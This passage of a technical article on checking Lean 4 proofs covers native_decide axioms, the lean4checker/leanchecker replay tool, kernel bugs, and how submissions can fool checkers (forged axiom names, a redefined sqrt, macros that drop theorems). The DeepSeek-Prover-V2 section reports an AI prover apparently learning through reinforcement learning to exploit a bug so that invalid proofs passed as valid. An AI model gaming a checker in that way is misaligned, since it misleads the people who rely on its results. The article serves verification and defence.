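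Carneiro suspected that many real problems were small enough for the kernel. Böving replied that almost every practical problem that survived the initial simplification produced a circuit of at least hundreds of nodes. He estimated that perhaps 0.1% of users would benefit from a kernel version. Carneiro objected that nobody could measure that share from Mathlib or Batteries, because neither library used the tactic, but Böving was thinking of research and industrial users.

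Böving and Carneiro also disagreed about how much trust `bv_decide` requires. Böving argued that the replacements it can use are limited to those in Lean's core library, which people can review. The manual similarly calls such uses "generally trustworthy" because the larger trusted code base is still fixed and vetted. Carneiro accepted that the set of replacements was limited if `bv_decide` had produced the proof, but doubted that anyone could confirm afterwards that it had. At the time, every use of native evaluation left the same axiom in the list, so the list did not distinguish uses by `bv_decide` from others.

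### One axiom for each computation

Until Lean 4.28, native evaluation used a general axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`. It allowed a proof to equate a Boolean computation with the result of running it, which the kernel obtained by calling compiled code. Such a proof's axiom list also contained `Lean.trustCompiler`, a marker that the developers added in Lean 4.2 after Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, reported that native evaluation could influence a proof without appearing in its axiom list.

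Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced a different arrangement in February 2026, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0 (2026-03-27)* (2026) includes it among the release's main changes. The tactic now runs the computation itself. If the result is `true`, the tactic declares a new axiom stating just that, and the kernel no longer calls the compiler. Breitner gave the lists for one test theorem before and after the change:

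```text
before: [propext, Classical.choice, Lean.ofReduceBool, Lean.trustCompiler, Quot.sound]
after:  [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5]
```

The long name at the end records the theorem, `bv_axiomCheck`, and the tactic that made the axiom. A reader can click on it in an editor to jump to the line responsible. A theorem that relies on several computations now lists several axioms. This addresses much of Carneiro's complaint for an honest project, because a maintainer can see which axioms came from `bv_decide`.

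A checker that permits only the three standard axioms needs no change, since it rejects both the old names and the new ones. A script that rejects proofs by looking for `Lean.ofReduceBool` or `Lean.trustCompiler` will stop detecting `native_decide` when the project upgrades, without reporting an error. Replacing the old names with the new ones isn't enough, because the Lean Language Reference for Lean 4.32 still described the old mechanism as deprecated, with removal to follow later.

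Even the old names were easy to misread. Hanson (2026), in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, noticed that a daily check of Mathlib by nanoda, an independent kernel, permitted that marker as an axiom. Hanson pointed out that the check would still catch `native_decide`, because the list of permitted axioms left out `Lean.ofReduceBool` and its counterpart for numbers, `Lean.ofReduceNat`. But someone reading the configuration could easily conclude that Mathlib accepted native evaluation.

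With Lean 4.28 or earlier, users of AXLE's `verify_proof` can permit native evaluation by adding those three fixed names to the list of exceptions. From 4.29 the names vary with the theorem, so Axiom Math's documentation suggests the pattern `<theorem_name>._native.native_decide.*`, which matches any ending. It advises against using such patterns on untrusted code, because an adversary can give a malicious axiom a matching name.

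A checker can't tell a genuine axiom from a forged one by reading its statement. A genuine axiom states that some computation equals `true`, but an author can write the same statement about a computation that returns `false` or that nobody ran. The checker would need to rerun the computation with a compiler and a set of replacements that the submission's author could not influence.

AXLE also has an option, off by default, that permits the axioms `bv_decide` generates and rejects any others. It has no effect before Lean 4.29, because in earlier versions the tactic used the same axiom as other proofs by compiled code.

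The manual warns that lean4checker and Comparator cannot check proofs by native evaluation, because they have no access to the compiler. Under the new arrangement, a checker without a compiler can confirm that the rest of the proof follows from the axiom, but it cannot check whether the axiom is true.

### Whether to accept it from AI provers

Lean's developers debated native evaluation well before language models began to use it. Cheval (2022), in *Type theory of lean 4*, asked whether the consistency proof for the previous version of Lean still applied to Lean 4. Carneiro, who wrote that proof, replied that the proof could cover native evaluation only by assuming that every compiled result agreed with the logic.

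Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original designer, wrote in the same discussion that he deeply regretted adding the feature. It was meant for people who already accepted large trusted code bases, such as users of verification tools that rely on complex solvers. The user who had wanted it never used it. De Moura feared that someone would prove an important theorem in Lean and then discover that the proof depended on a compiler bug. Native evaluation also made independent checking harder, because each outside checker would need an efficient evaluator.

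Carneiro thought the feature had a place, as long as people were open about what they were trusting. Some proofs, such as the original proof of the four-colour theorem, need an enormous computation, and Carneiro preferred that computation to be connected to a formal proof. Kevin Buzzard added that mathematicians already accept much weaker evidence. The proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, relies on purpose-built code for numbers below about 10³⁰, and perhaps nobody except the people who wrote it examined that code.

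Carneiro and de Moura nevertheless agreed that Mathlib should ban native evaluation, except possibly in a clearly marked folder. In May 2025, Rothgang (2025) pointed out in *Linter for native_decide* that Mathlib's automated checks still did not look for the tactic, and proposed a linter that would.

These arguments depended on a person having written the computation and taking responsibility for it. By December 2025, AI systems including Aristotle, Kimina Prover and Claude Opus 4.5 had produced proofs containing `native_decide` (GasStationManager, 2025, *Automated verification of native_decide*). GasStationManager considered most of these uses benign, as they were usually small calculations such as the base cases of an induction. But the tactic also had known exploits that prove `False`, and someone who receives a machine-generated proof cannot quickly tell whether its use of the tactic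 is benign.

GasStationManager proposed counting a use of `native_decide` as verified only if there is a second Lean proof of the same goal that doesn't use it. An AI agent would look for that proof. In tests on Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a few of Kimina Prover's published solutions, the agent replaced every use it attempted, although some took longer than others. A project could keep both versions, the fast one for everyday use and the slow one as a safeguard.

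Böving objected that this would not work for the computations that most need native speed. A record of how a program checked a gigabyte-sized certificate would also take up gigabytes, and would be as hard for the kernel to check as the original problem. The objection is sound for `bv_decide`, but GasStationManager's proposal was for the small calculations in AI proofs, which the kernel can usually handle. If the agent finds a replacement, the theorem no longer depends on the compiler. Failing to find one does not show that the original claim is false.

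Mirek Olšák took the opposite view and hoped that `native_decide` would eventually become trusted, since someone could verify the compiler and Lean could record which untrusted functions each computation used. Böving answered that the developers did not want to repair a correctness proof every time they changed the compiler, and thought a separate, trustworthy evaluator was more realistic. In the earlier thread with Voss, Carneiro had suggested the more modest step of permitting only an approved set of replacements.

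Developers could also make the kernel itself faster, and Carneiro thought there was plenty of room for this, but it has risks too. Lean's kernel has come to handle more operations specially over time, and Carneiro counted two soundness bugs that had come from this. Jason Rute suggested that developers could use Lean4Lean to prove such improvements correct before adopting them.

For AI output that no one has read, refusing native evaluation seems better justified than accepting it. Its speed matters least for the short calculations AI provers usually use it for, and a checker that accepts it must trust every replacement the submission includes. The axiom list also doesn't distinguish a benign use from an exploit. Kim Morrison, another Lean developer, thought the real solution was to keep reminding the owners of AI provers that `native_decide` should be off by default. Morrison also hoped that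 new automation would cover the small calculations within a year.

Two months later, *Experimental `cbv` and `cbv_decide` tactic in nightly* (Różowski, 2026) introduced tactics that evaluate programs more efficiently than `rfl`, without additional axioms or trust in the compiler. In one example, which tests whether the 200th Fibonacci number is divisible by 3, a proof by `rfl` fails and `cbv` succeeds. The developers had significantly expanded `cbv` by May (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.30.0 (2026-05-26)*, 2026). If it can handle most of the base cases that AI provers now prove with `native_decide`, a checker that refuses native evaluation will reject few valid proofs.

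## Re-checking stored proofs with lean4checker and leanchecker

The command `#print axioms` reads the environment without verifying that the kernel has checked its contents. On 23 September, Limperg (2023) warned the Lean community's forum in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs* that a metaprogram can bypass the kernel's check. It can copy the environment, add a theorem with a meaningless proof, and have Lean use the copy from then on. Later proofs can then cite the theorem like any other. Limperg used this method to add a proof of `False`. Kevin Buzzard ran `#print axioms` on a theorem that used it, and Lean reported that the theorem depended on no axioms.

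Buzzard, who was working towards a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, wondered how to answer someone who accused him of cheating in this way. Limperg did not think ordinary users were in much danger. The most realistic abuse Limperg could think of was academic fraud, in which a scientist hides the trick inside an impressive automated tactic. Even then, other users might notice the tactic proving false statements. Eric Wieser saw a risk to honest users as well, because a mistake in the Lean code that automatically writes routine definitions and lemmas could add declarations without sending them to the kernel.

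Mario Carneiro had known about the problem for some time but had not wanted to make much of it, because it follows from the design of Lean 4. The environment in Lean 4 is ordinary Lean data that any Lean program can construct, whereas in Lean 3 it was a C++ object that user code could change only through approved functions. Carneiro did not call this a soundness bug, since the trick skips the check altogether and leaves the logic unaffected. That description is fair, but someone who has only a compiled file still can't assume that its proofs were checked.

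### Closing the interface or checking again

Arthur Adjedj proposed letting user code change the environment only through the function that sends each new declaration to the kernel. Adam Topaz objected that control over the whole system was one of Lean 4's attractions. Wieser suggested that the open design has a practical use because it lets a program save an environment and reload it later without repeating every check.

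Sebastian Ullrich, a Lean developer, raised the more basic problem that metaprograms run in the same process as the kernel. Joachim Breitner added that they could in theory replace the kernel with a tampered one. Adjedj's restriction would have stopped Limperg's example and probably most accidents, but not a determined attacker.

Wieser also tried a command, run inside Lean, that compares a theorem's proof with its statement. Kyle Miller improved it and then found that it still failed if declarations referred to one another in a circle. The checker must therefore test each proof and also make sure that it cites only declarations that the kernel accepted earlier.

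Ullrich suggested a small Lean program that would load the .olean files and send every declaration in them to the kernel again, without running any metaprograms. Leonardo de Moura then said that the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, planned to start with a checker of this kind, then add support for a format for exporting finished proofs from Lean, and eventually have a Lean 4 version of an independent checker written in Rust.

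The next day, Kim Morrison had a prototype of what became lean4checker. It rejected Limperg's theorem because the proof did not have the type `False`. It rejected a second example because the theorem cited itself, and the kernel did not have that theorem yet.

### How replay works

Replay means sending stored declarations through the kernel again. For a single module, which is one Lean source file, lean4checker proceeds as follows:

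1. It reads the module's .olean file and loads the environment that the module's imports provide.
2. It collects the constants that the module itself added, leaves out unsafe and partial definitions, and marks the rest as remaining.
3. It takes a remaining constant, marks it as pending, and finds every constant that its type and value mention. If any of those are still remaining, it deals with them first.
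4. It rebuilds the declaration from the stored record and hands it to the kernel, which checks it as if for the first time. If the kernel rejects it, replay stops with an error.
5. For a data type defined by cases, the kernel regenerates the parts that follow from the definition. Replay sets the stored versions of those parts aside.
6. When no constants remain, it compares the stored parts with the regenerated ones and reports an error if any differ.

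In the file from the start, replay might begin with the theorem `plusOne_eq_succ`. The theorem's statement mentions the definition `plusOne`, which has not been replayed yet, so replay sends the definition to the kernel first and then the theorem.

The pending mark deals with circular proofs. Suppose two bogus lemmas cite each other. Replay starts on the first, turns to the second, and finds that the second cites the first, which is already pending. It then sends the second lemma to the kernel without starting on the first again, and the kernel rejects the second for citing an unknown constant.

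Steps 5 and 6 concern inductive types, which an author defines by listing their constructors, the ways to build their elements. The natural numbers have two, zero and successor. The kernel uses the constructors to derive a recursor, which serves as the principle of induction. According to Lean's documentation, replay checks that the stored constructors and recursors are identical to the ones the kernel generates, rather than sending them to the kernel. Without this check, someone could store an induction principle that omits the inductive step, and then prove that anything true of zero is true of every number.

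Replay can also move constants safely from one environment to another, according to the same documentation. This is why the function is part of Lean and not of the checker. Morrison (2024) recalled in *Lean.Replay* that the REPL, a program that lets other software send commands to Lean, also uses it. Limperg added that Aesop, the proof-search library, has to merge environments from different branches of its search, and that replaying the constants seemed safer than copying them.

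The replay function changed in 2026. Lean now processes declarations in parallel and keeps a working environment, which tracks unfinished tasks, separate from the kernel's environment. The old replay function returned a working environment, which it got by calling a conversion function that the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.34.0 describe as unstable. The new function returns the kernel's environment directly. Developers of other checkers need to adjust their code, although the old name still works for now.

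### Default mode and --fresh

By default, the checker does not re-check the modules that a file imports. If a submission is a single file that imports Mathlib, the checker replays only the declarations in that file, so the result relies on Mathlib being sound. If the submission also has a helper file, a bogus lemma there will go unnoticed unless the user checks that file too.

Running lean4checker without naming a module avoids this oversight. Lean's *Deprecated*, the notice and manual in the tool's old repository, says the command checks every .olean file on the search path in parallel, including those of Lean itself and all the project's dependencies.

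The `--fresh` option starts from an empty environment and replays the module's own constants and all the imported ones. It runs on a single thread and, according to the manual, may be much slower. Replaying the imports takes most of the time. If a file imports all of Mathlib, checking even a ten-line theorem in it means replaying all of Mathlib.

The Lean Language Reference recommends `--fresh` for the module that contains the theorem, but allows users to save time by skipping libraries they trust. For a pipeline that receives thousands of proofs against the same version of Mathlib, replaying Mathlib once and then checking each submission in the default mode is more efficient than repeating the full replay each time. This is safe only if no submission can alter the stored Mathlib files. Building a submission runs its code, so the operator has to prevent such changes separately.

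### What replay catches

Replay finds invalid declarations however they got into the environment. The kernel rejects the stored proof whether it came from a malicious metaprogram or a faulty library function. Replay works even if the author turned off the kernel's check during the build with `debug.skipKernelTC`, because the checker calls the kernel itself.

The manual's list also includes bugs in how Lean handles the kernel's state, for example in parallel processing or imports. These can matter even when nobody has acted dishonestly. During a parallel build, Lean can display a theorem while its proof is still in progress, and a bookkeeping bug could make the displayed result differ from what the kernel accepted. Replay does not depend on that bookkeeping, because it starts from the stored declarations and checks each one after those it depends on.

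The manual recommends running the checker in continuous integration, the automatic build that follows each change to a project, as protection against bugs in Lean and "a deterrent against simple attacks". Projects on GitHub can turn on the check with one line of configuration in lean-action, a ready-made build script.

### From lean4checker to leanchecker

De Moura said in 2023 that the checker did not have to be part of Lean's core. For more than two years it was a separate program that users had to build themselves. Lean has included it as `leanchecker` since version 4.28.0, released on 17 February 2026. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), elan, which installs Lean, already recognised the name. The name is older than Lean 4, since *Lean 3.28.0c* (Chen, 2021) lists improved error messages for a Lean 3 `leanchecker`.

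Users can now run the checker from a project's folder with no further installation:

```text
lake env leanchecker
lake env leanchecker Mathlib.Data.Nat.Basic
lake env leanchecker --fresh Mathlib
```

The first command checks the project, the second a single module, and the third replays Mathlib and everything it imports. Lean's developers have deprecated the lean4checker repository and announced that they will archive it. Lean has kept leanchecker since then, and openports.pl's *The math/lean port* lists it among the files that the OpenBSD package of Lean 4.35.0 installs.

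In the manual's edition for Lean 4.32, four versions after the merger, the chapter on validating proofs still gives instructions for running lean4checker. They otherwise apply, but a newcomer who searches for the old name will find the deprecated repository.

### Axioms and compiled code pass through

Replay does not reject added axioms, because the kernel accepts any well-formed axiom. The placeholder axiom `sorryAx` is part of Lean's core library, so a theorem whose proof uses `sorry` also passes.

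This surprised some experienced users. When Rute (2025), in *What are all the checks in Mathlib*, asked whether lean4checker or anything else tested Mathlib for extra axioms, Yury Kudryashov replied that, as far as he knew, nothing did. Mathlib relied on Lean's warning for `sorry` and on its reviewers, who read metaprograms and would reject a contribution that declared an axiom. Kudryashov acknowledged that this did not guarantee protection against someone deliberately trying to fool the reviewers. The policy is reasonable for a library in which people read every change, but it does not help with proofs that nobody reads.

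The Equational Theories Project, a large collaboration on which algebraic laws imply which others, had 10,657 explicit proofs that one law implies another and 586,925 explicit refutations. In the discussion that Rute (2025) began with *Checks for correctness*, David Renshaw explained that the project ran lean4checker and also collected the axioms of every result carrying a particular label. Andrés Goens pointed out that an ordinary program worked out the further implications that followed from the explicit ones. Neither check covered that step, so anyone who relied on the complete list had to trust the program.

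Wieser's May 2025 request for an option to forbid nonstandard axioms does not seem to have led to one. The `leanchecker` documentation describes the three commands above but no option for reporting or restricting axioms. The announcement in the 4.28.0 notes does not mention one either, and the manual still uses `#print axioms` to check axioms. A pipeline has to run both `leanchecker` and `#print axioms`, and should accept the axiom list only if replay succeeds.

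lean4checker used to reject proofs by native evaluation (`native_decide`). In May 2025 Shreyas Srinivas, a member of the equational project, remarked that the project would therefore find out if someone had used the tactic. Since Lean 4.29, `native_decide` has recorded its answer as an axiom, which replay accepts. Anyone who relied on lean4checker to keep `native_decide` out of a project now needs to check the axiom list instead.

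The unsafe and partial definitions that replay skips are less of a concern, because no theorem can depend on one. If a proof referred to a constant that replay had skipped, the kernel would reject the proof. Replay still checks the opaque constant that represents a `partial` function in proofs.

### Faults in the kernel and in the file

The 4.28.0 release notes describe the program as an "external checker", while its manual states that it is "not an external verifier". It is external in that it runs in a separate process after the build, but it uses Lean's own kernel. If the kernel wrongly accepts a proof during the build, it will normally accept it again on replay.

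According to the post-mortem quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July 2026 that contained no `sorry`. The conjecture is a famous open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in how the kernel handled certain inductive types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, and the developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

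According to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.2, the bug worked even against Comparator, the strictest of Lean's recommended checks. Like lean4checker, Comparator replays proofs through the official kernel, so lean4checker would presumably have accepted the disproof. Replay does guard against the bug described in the Lean (2026) notes for 4.32.1, which Patrick Hulin had found earlier that month. That bug needed a metaprogram running alongside the kernel, and replay runs no metaprograms.

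Comparing recursors has the same weakness, since the kernel generates both copies. In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported a flaw that the company's internal models had found. The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that made later results depend on the order of the comparisons. A carefully built input could use this to make the kernel generate a recursor whose stated type disagreed with how it computed, which allowed a proof of `False`. A stored copy of such a recursor could match the regenerated one exactly. According to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.1, the developers fixed the flaw and also had the kernel type-check every recursor it generates. Catching unknown faults requires an independently written kernel, such as Carneiro's Lean4Lean.

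The checker also reads the .olean file without first validating its format. An attacker who can write the file directly could include invalid pointers or malformed text that interfere with the checker before the kernel checks any proofs. Accidents can also damage the file. Until version 4.34.0, a build that ran out of disk space could leave a truncated .olean file without reporting an error.

Replay also happens after the build, and the manual warns that a determined attacker's code may already have compromised the machine by then. For instance, that code could replace `leanchecker` with a program that always reports success.

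### Theorems that never reached the file

Replay checks only the declarations it finds in the .olean file, so a theorem that never got there cannot fail the check. Morrison noted in the Mathlib discussion that a macro of a couple of lines can make every theorem after it expand to nothing. The source would still show the theorems, and the checker would report no error. Kudryashov said that if Lean silently dropped a theorem, Mathlib's maintainers would not notice until someone tried to use it. Rute had asked about this because a false result from the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had passed lean4checker in this way.

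Mathlib's automated checks could not detect an altered statement either, because they had nothing to compare it with. Replay confirms that a stored proof has the stored type, but it cannot check whether that is the type the reader expected. Morrison pointed out that it is easy to test whether a theorem with a given name and type exists, and that the programs that grade students' Lean exercises already do so. Unlike `leanchecker`, those programs take the expected statement as input.

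## The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 case of 2025

The missing theorem that Rute asked Mathlib's maintainers about came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model for writing Lean proofs that the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of April 2025. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, reported that the larger of its two versions, with 671 billion parameters, proved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which are drawn from the Putnam university competition. Jiang (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, posted the PutnamBench record on the Lean forum. The next day Wang Jingting, who had tried the smaller version (7 billion parameters) and thought it worked well, pointed out that both sample proofs in the paper's appendix used the tactic `apply?` and otherwise proved nothing of substance.

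The `apply?` tactic searches the library for lemmas that fit the goal and prints suggestions. The author then replaces `apply?` with one of them. If no suggestion finishes the goal, the tactic fills the gap with the placeholder axiom `sorryAx` so that the author can keep working. Lean should then warn that the theorem is unfinished.

Forum members took most of a day to work out why DeepSeek had seen no such warning. Auguste Poiroux rechecked the published miniF2F proofs and reported no problems, but Pietro Monticone then found a failed `apply?` in one of them. Some people blamed the REPL, the program through which DeepSeek ran Lean. Others suspected that the tactic's roughly 800 lines of suggestions had crowded out the warning. They were confused partly because they were testing on different versions of Lean. Recent versions printed the warning, but DeepSeek had used Lean 4.9.0, from the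 previous July, which did not.

### How the theorem disappeared

Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the problem to a two-line "proof" of `False` and traced what Lean did with it. The fault needs a failed `apply?` and a second mistake, which concerns universes. Lean sorts types into numbered levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes like the one about the set of all sets. In Lean 4.9.0 the two mistakes combined as follows:

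1. `apply?` fails and fills the gap with `sorryAx`. It marks the placeholder as synthetic, as if Lean had already reported an error there, but reports none.
2. The proof also mentions something whose universe level the theorem's statement does not determine. Lean raises an error about this.
3. The content of the error message includes the synthetic placeholder. Lean hides such messages, on the assumption that the user has already seen the original error.
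4. The hidden error still stops elaboration before Lean sends the theorem to the kernel. Lean issues the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'" only at that later stage, so the warning never appears either.

Lean therefore finished without reporting a problem, but it did not add the theorem to the environment. Kim Morrison called this a bad user interface bug but not a soundness bug, since nobody could use the supposed proof of `False` to prove anything else.

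Lean 4.13.0 had already removed the fault by moving the universe check to a later stage and letting elaboration continue after an error. The theorem then reached the environment with its placeholder, and the warning appeared. While investigating, Zhu found a related fault in the then-current version, involving a `partial` definition, which the developers fixed in a release candidate for Lean 4.20.0. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of Lean benchmarks, describes the two faults as a single bug in versions before 4.20.0, but DeepSeek's proofs depended on the older one.

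### How many proofs, and from which model

Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected proofs, one for a miniF2F problem and two for PutnamBench problems. They attribute the two PutnamBench proofs to the 7B model. The evidence for one of these two is weaker because Zhu could not get it to compile as printed. Its indentation was wrong, possibly because someone had miscopied it into the paper.

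The true count is probably higher than three. DeepSeek had presented the trick as a discovery. According to *deepseek prover v2 overview*, a summary of the paper, the 7B model used the function `Cardinal.toNat` to solve 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671B model had missed. The function turns a cardinal, which measures the size of a possibly infinite set, into an ordinary number. It also leaves a universe level undetermined, which is the second mistake required for the fault. Zhu strongly suspected that every 7B proof using the function was invalid for the same reason.

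DeepSeek said little in public. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version and on early ideas for this one, told the forum that the team was on holiday and later that it was verifying its results with the benchmarks' maintainers. DeepSeek revised its paper that summer. GasStationManager reported in Jiang's thread that, in the revision, the company acknowledged that the 7B model had used the bug on several PutnamBench problems but said the behaviour did not appear in the 671B model's output.

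The corrections that came with the revision cast doubt on the second statement. DeepSeek removed the bad miniF2F proof from its published solutions and lowered one entry in the table of problems solved by the 671B model from 18 out of 18 to 17. GasStationManager took this as evidence that the larger model had written that proof.

The headline scores hardly changed. The bad miniF2F proof was in the validation half of the benchmark, so it did not count towards the 88.9%. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran the 49 submitted proofs through SafeVerify, and all of them passed. The PutnamBench score still fell to 47 out of 657, for a reason unrelated to `apply?`. Tsoukalas found mistakes in two of the problem statements that had made the problems too easy.

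### What each check would have shown

The table shows how the checks treat such a proof in Lean 4.9.0.

| Check | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Build, even with warnings treated as failures | passes | Lean reports no error and no `sorry` warning |
| Text search for `sorry` | passes | the source has `apply?` where the placeholder would be |
| `#print axioms` on the theorem | fails | unknown constant |
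| Citing the theorem in a later line | fails | unknown identifier |
| Replay with lean4checker | passes | the stored file does not contain the theorem |
| Comparison with a reference file | fails | the named theorem is missing from the submission |

One forum member found the miniF2F proof by searching for `apply?`. Kevin Buzzard noted that Mathlib's automated checks would have rejected it, because they don't allow tactics that leave suggestions in the build output. Both methods rely on `apply?` being conspicuous, and another tactic with the same fault might print nothing.

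`#print axioms` reveals the problem by failing to print a list of axioms, because there is no theorem to inspect. A script that only searches the output for `sorryAx` would therefore still accept the proof. In Jiang's thread, Rute's version of the usual allowlist check also requires the command to print a list, which shows that the theorem exists.

Even that rule would have failed on the newest version, Lean 4.19.0, because of the fault in the axiom collector described earlier. Zhu found the fault while debugging this proof. The build still showed an error on 4.19.0, so a pipeline had to check both the build and the axiom list to be safe on both versions.

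Replay passes because it checks only what is in the .olean file. In the discussion that Rute began, Mario Carneiro said that checking that such a file is well formed is not enough, "since it could just be empty".

Morrison thought that anyone running an AI pipeline or grading students should be responsible for confirming that the theorem exists. Rob Lewis's autograder, a program for marking students' Lean exercises, already did this. Lewis adapted it to Lean 4.9.0 within hours, and it reported "Declaration not found in submission" for a small example of the fault. SafeVerify gave the same result for the actual miniF2F proof.

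Ammanamanchi and colleagues nevertheless list the `apply?` bug among the problems that Comparator does not address, because it "operated below the tactic layer". This is hard to reconcile with how Comparator works. The bug gets past checks that accept a file when Lean reports no problems. Comparator has to find the theorem in the exported proof and match its statement with the one in the challenge file, which it can't do if the theorem is missing. The two older tools caught the bug for the same reason. Ammanamanchi and colleagues are right if they mean only that Comparator does not stop Lean from silently dropping a theorem, but such a theorem should not pass Comparator.

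### What the training rewarded

In each round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek took 256 problems and had the model write 32 proofs of each. A proof received a reward of 1 if the checker accepted it and 0 if not, and training made outputs like those rewarded more likely. Xin said that the previous version's checker had relied on Lean's warning messages and expected that this one did too. If so, a proof that made Lean silently drop the theorem received the same reward as a valid one.

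An accepted proof could also spread through training data. Ren and colleagues added successful proofs from an earlier stage of training to the examples the model learned from, and trained the 7B model on output from the 671B model's reinforcement learning. The habit could have passed from the larger model to the smaller one, although nothing published shows which model it appeared in first.

Forum members disagreed about whether the model had learned to exploit the checker. Zhu at first thought the failed `apply?` and the universe problem had coincided by chance. In the 439 published miniF2F solutions, `apply?` appeared only once. Rute found this surprising, since a model that had learned the trick could have used it on everything. Leni Aniva suggested that DeepSeek had probably not trained the model long enough for the trick to become dominant.

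The miniF2F proof looks more like a failed attempt than a deliberate trick. The model used `apply?` where it needed the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, a well-known result. It had also misstated the inequality. Zhu noticed that the exponent 1/m used whole-number division, which gives 0 whenever m is greater than 1. The step therefore claimed that the average of any two or more non-negative numbers is at least 1, which no tactic could have proved.

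Zhu changed to the opposite view after discovering that `Cardinal.toNat` triggered the same fault. The 7B model had used the function "completely out of the blue" in problems about ordinary numbers, where it had no reason to mention infinite sets. A failed `apply?` would normally produce a warning and an undetermined universe level would produce an error, so neither mistake alone would have earned a reward. The model kept making the two mistakes together, probably because it had been rewarded for doing so.

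The second view seems more likely for the 7B model. The single miniF2F proof could still be an accident. Neither view requires the model to have understood the checker or intended to deceive it. Rute used the term "reward hacking" for a model that tries things at random and repeats what works. Nobody on the forum had seen the model's reasoning for these proofs, and Rute thought it might have presented `apply?` as a legitimate step.

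GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, concluded more generally that if a checker has a flaw, a model that explores enough will find it, and training will then teach the model to exploit it without alerting the developers. A gross flaw is easier to notice. Rute expected that a model that discovered how to switch off the kernel's check would quickly become useless, and that its developers would never release it. But the flaw in this case was subtle enough that it wasn't caught before publication.

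GasStationManager suggested planting false statements among the training problems, so that any accepted proof of one would expose a faulty checker. Discarding models caught this way might leave those that had learned to avoid the planted statements. Rute also doubted that a language model would try to prove an obviously false statement, though it might try a less obvious one.

GasStationManager also suggested having a second language model read each proof without access to Lean. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both spotted the `apply?` step in the miniF2F proof. They also rejected a valid proof from the same collection, so a pipeline could use such a model to flag proofs for inspection but not to decide which to accept.

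### Rute's proposal for an official checker

In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) advised DeepSeek to combine a build, `#print axioms`, lean4checker and the autograder. Two days later, on 7 May, Rute proposed replacing this combination with one official tool. Users had believed that only a metaprogram placed before a theorem could make it disappear or change its meaning, but the DeepSeek proofs had made theorems disappear with everyday tactics inside the proof. Rute worried that the next such bug might come from a more powerful tactic and alter the theorem instead of dropping it, which a human reader would be unlikely to notice.

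Besides tracking axioms, the tool would check exported proofs with a trusted kernel and compare the submitted theorem with a trusted reference. For the comparison, it would look up the same name in both files and require the same type. Rute wanted it to cope with three kinds of task, in increasing order of difficulty:

- The submission proves a given theorem and may add its own lemmas, definitions and metaprograms.
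- The submission supplies a missing definition as well as a proof about it, as in a competition problem that asks for an answer.
- The submission proves a theorem in an unfinished project. It may rely on the project's existing `sorry` placeholders but may not add any.

The Lean FRO would maintain the tool, and a written specification would let others build their own versions, including a formally verified one in Lean4Lean. The tool would be allowed to reject some valid proofs but must never accept an invalid one, and it should have no known exploits through tactics or macros.

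Chris Bailey doubted that one tool could suit everyone. He thought a full replay was reasonable for a celebrated result but too slow for a training loop, and he expected AI companies to put their own needs first. In response, Rute proposed running fast checks during training and repeating the strict ones periodically and on any published result.

Carneiro objected to the design because Lean does not handle two unrelated environments well, and because stating the target as a theorem with `sorry` made it too easy for a submission to cite the unfinished theorem as its proof. Carneiro preferred to define the target proposition once and have the kernel check whether the submitted theorem proved it. Rute replied that AI developers do not usually write their problems this way, and that the approach becomes awkward when a submission must also supply a definition. SafeVerify already handled such cases,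 but Carneiro thought it would be hard to write a formal specification for it. Rute agreed that without one, nobody could say whether such a tool was correct.

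## Checking a submission against a trusted statement

A submission can have a clean axiom list and replay successfully, yet prove an easier theorem under the expected name. The comparison that Rute asked for detects this substitution. *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?* (Patel, 2025) describes the usual situation, in which the recipient has a problem file with one `sorry` and a solution file that compiles without warnings. The recipient wants to know whether the solution proves that problem or a slightly altered one.

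### A square root that changes nothing

Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, a paper on Axiom Math's web service, give a small example. The requested theorem is `sqrt 4 = 4`, where `sqrt` is Mathlib's square root. The theorem is false, because the square root of 4 is 2, so no valid proof exists. The submission nevertheless appears to prove it:

1. It creates a namespace (a prefix that groups related names) called `hack` and defines a function there called `sqrt`, which returns its input unchanged. The function's full name is `hack.sqrt`.
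2. It opens the namespace, so that later lines can use the short name.
3. It states the theorem with the expected name and the expected text, `sqrt 4 = 4`, and proves it with `rfl`.

The elaborator reads the short name as `hack.sqrt`. The kernel unfolds `hack.sqrt 4` to 4, finds that both sides are the same, and accepts the proof. This is correct, because the theorem it received is true. The proof needs no added axiom, and replay succeeds because the term has the type stored with it. Comparing the source text of the two statements doesn't reveal the difference either, since they contain the same characters.

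The difference shows up in the elaborated types, where every name appears in full:

```text
requested:  Real.sqrt 4 = 4
submitted:  hack.sqrt 4 = 4
```

Axiom Math's `verify_proof` compares the two types and rejects the submission, with an error message that shows both.

Matching theorem types are not enough when the problem comes with its own definitions. Suppose the trusted file defines a property `IsSolution`, and the theorem to prove is `IsSolution 7`. A submission could keep the name but weaken the definition so that every number satisfies it. The two theorem types would still be identical, so a checker must also compare the definitions they use, and a thorough checker compares every definition those depend on.

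### Instances, notation and variables

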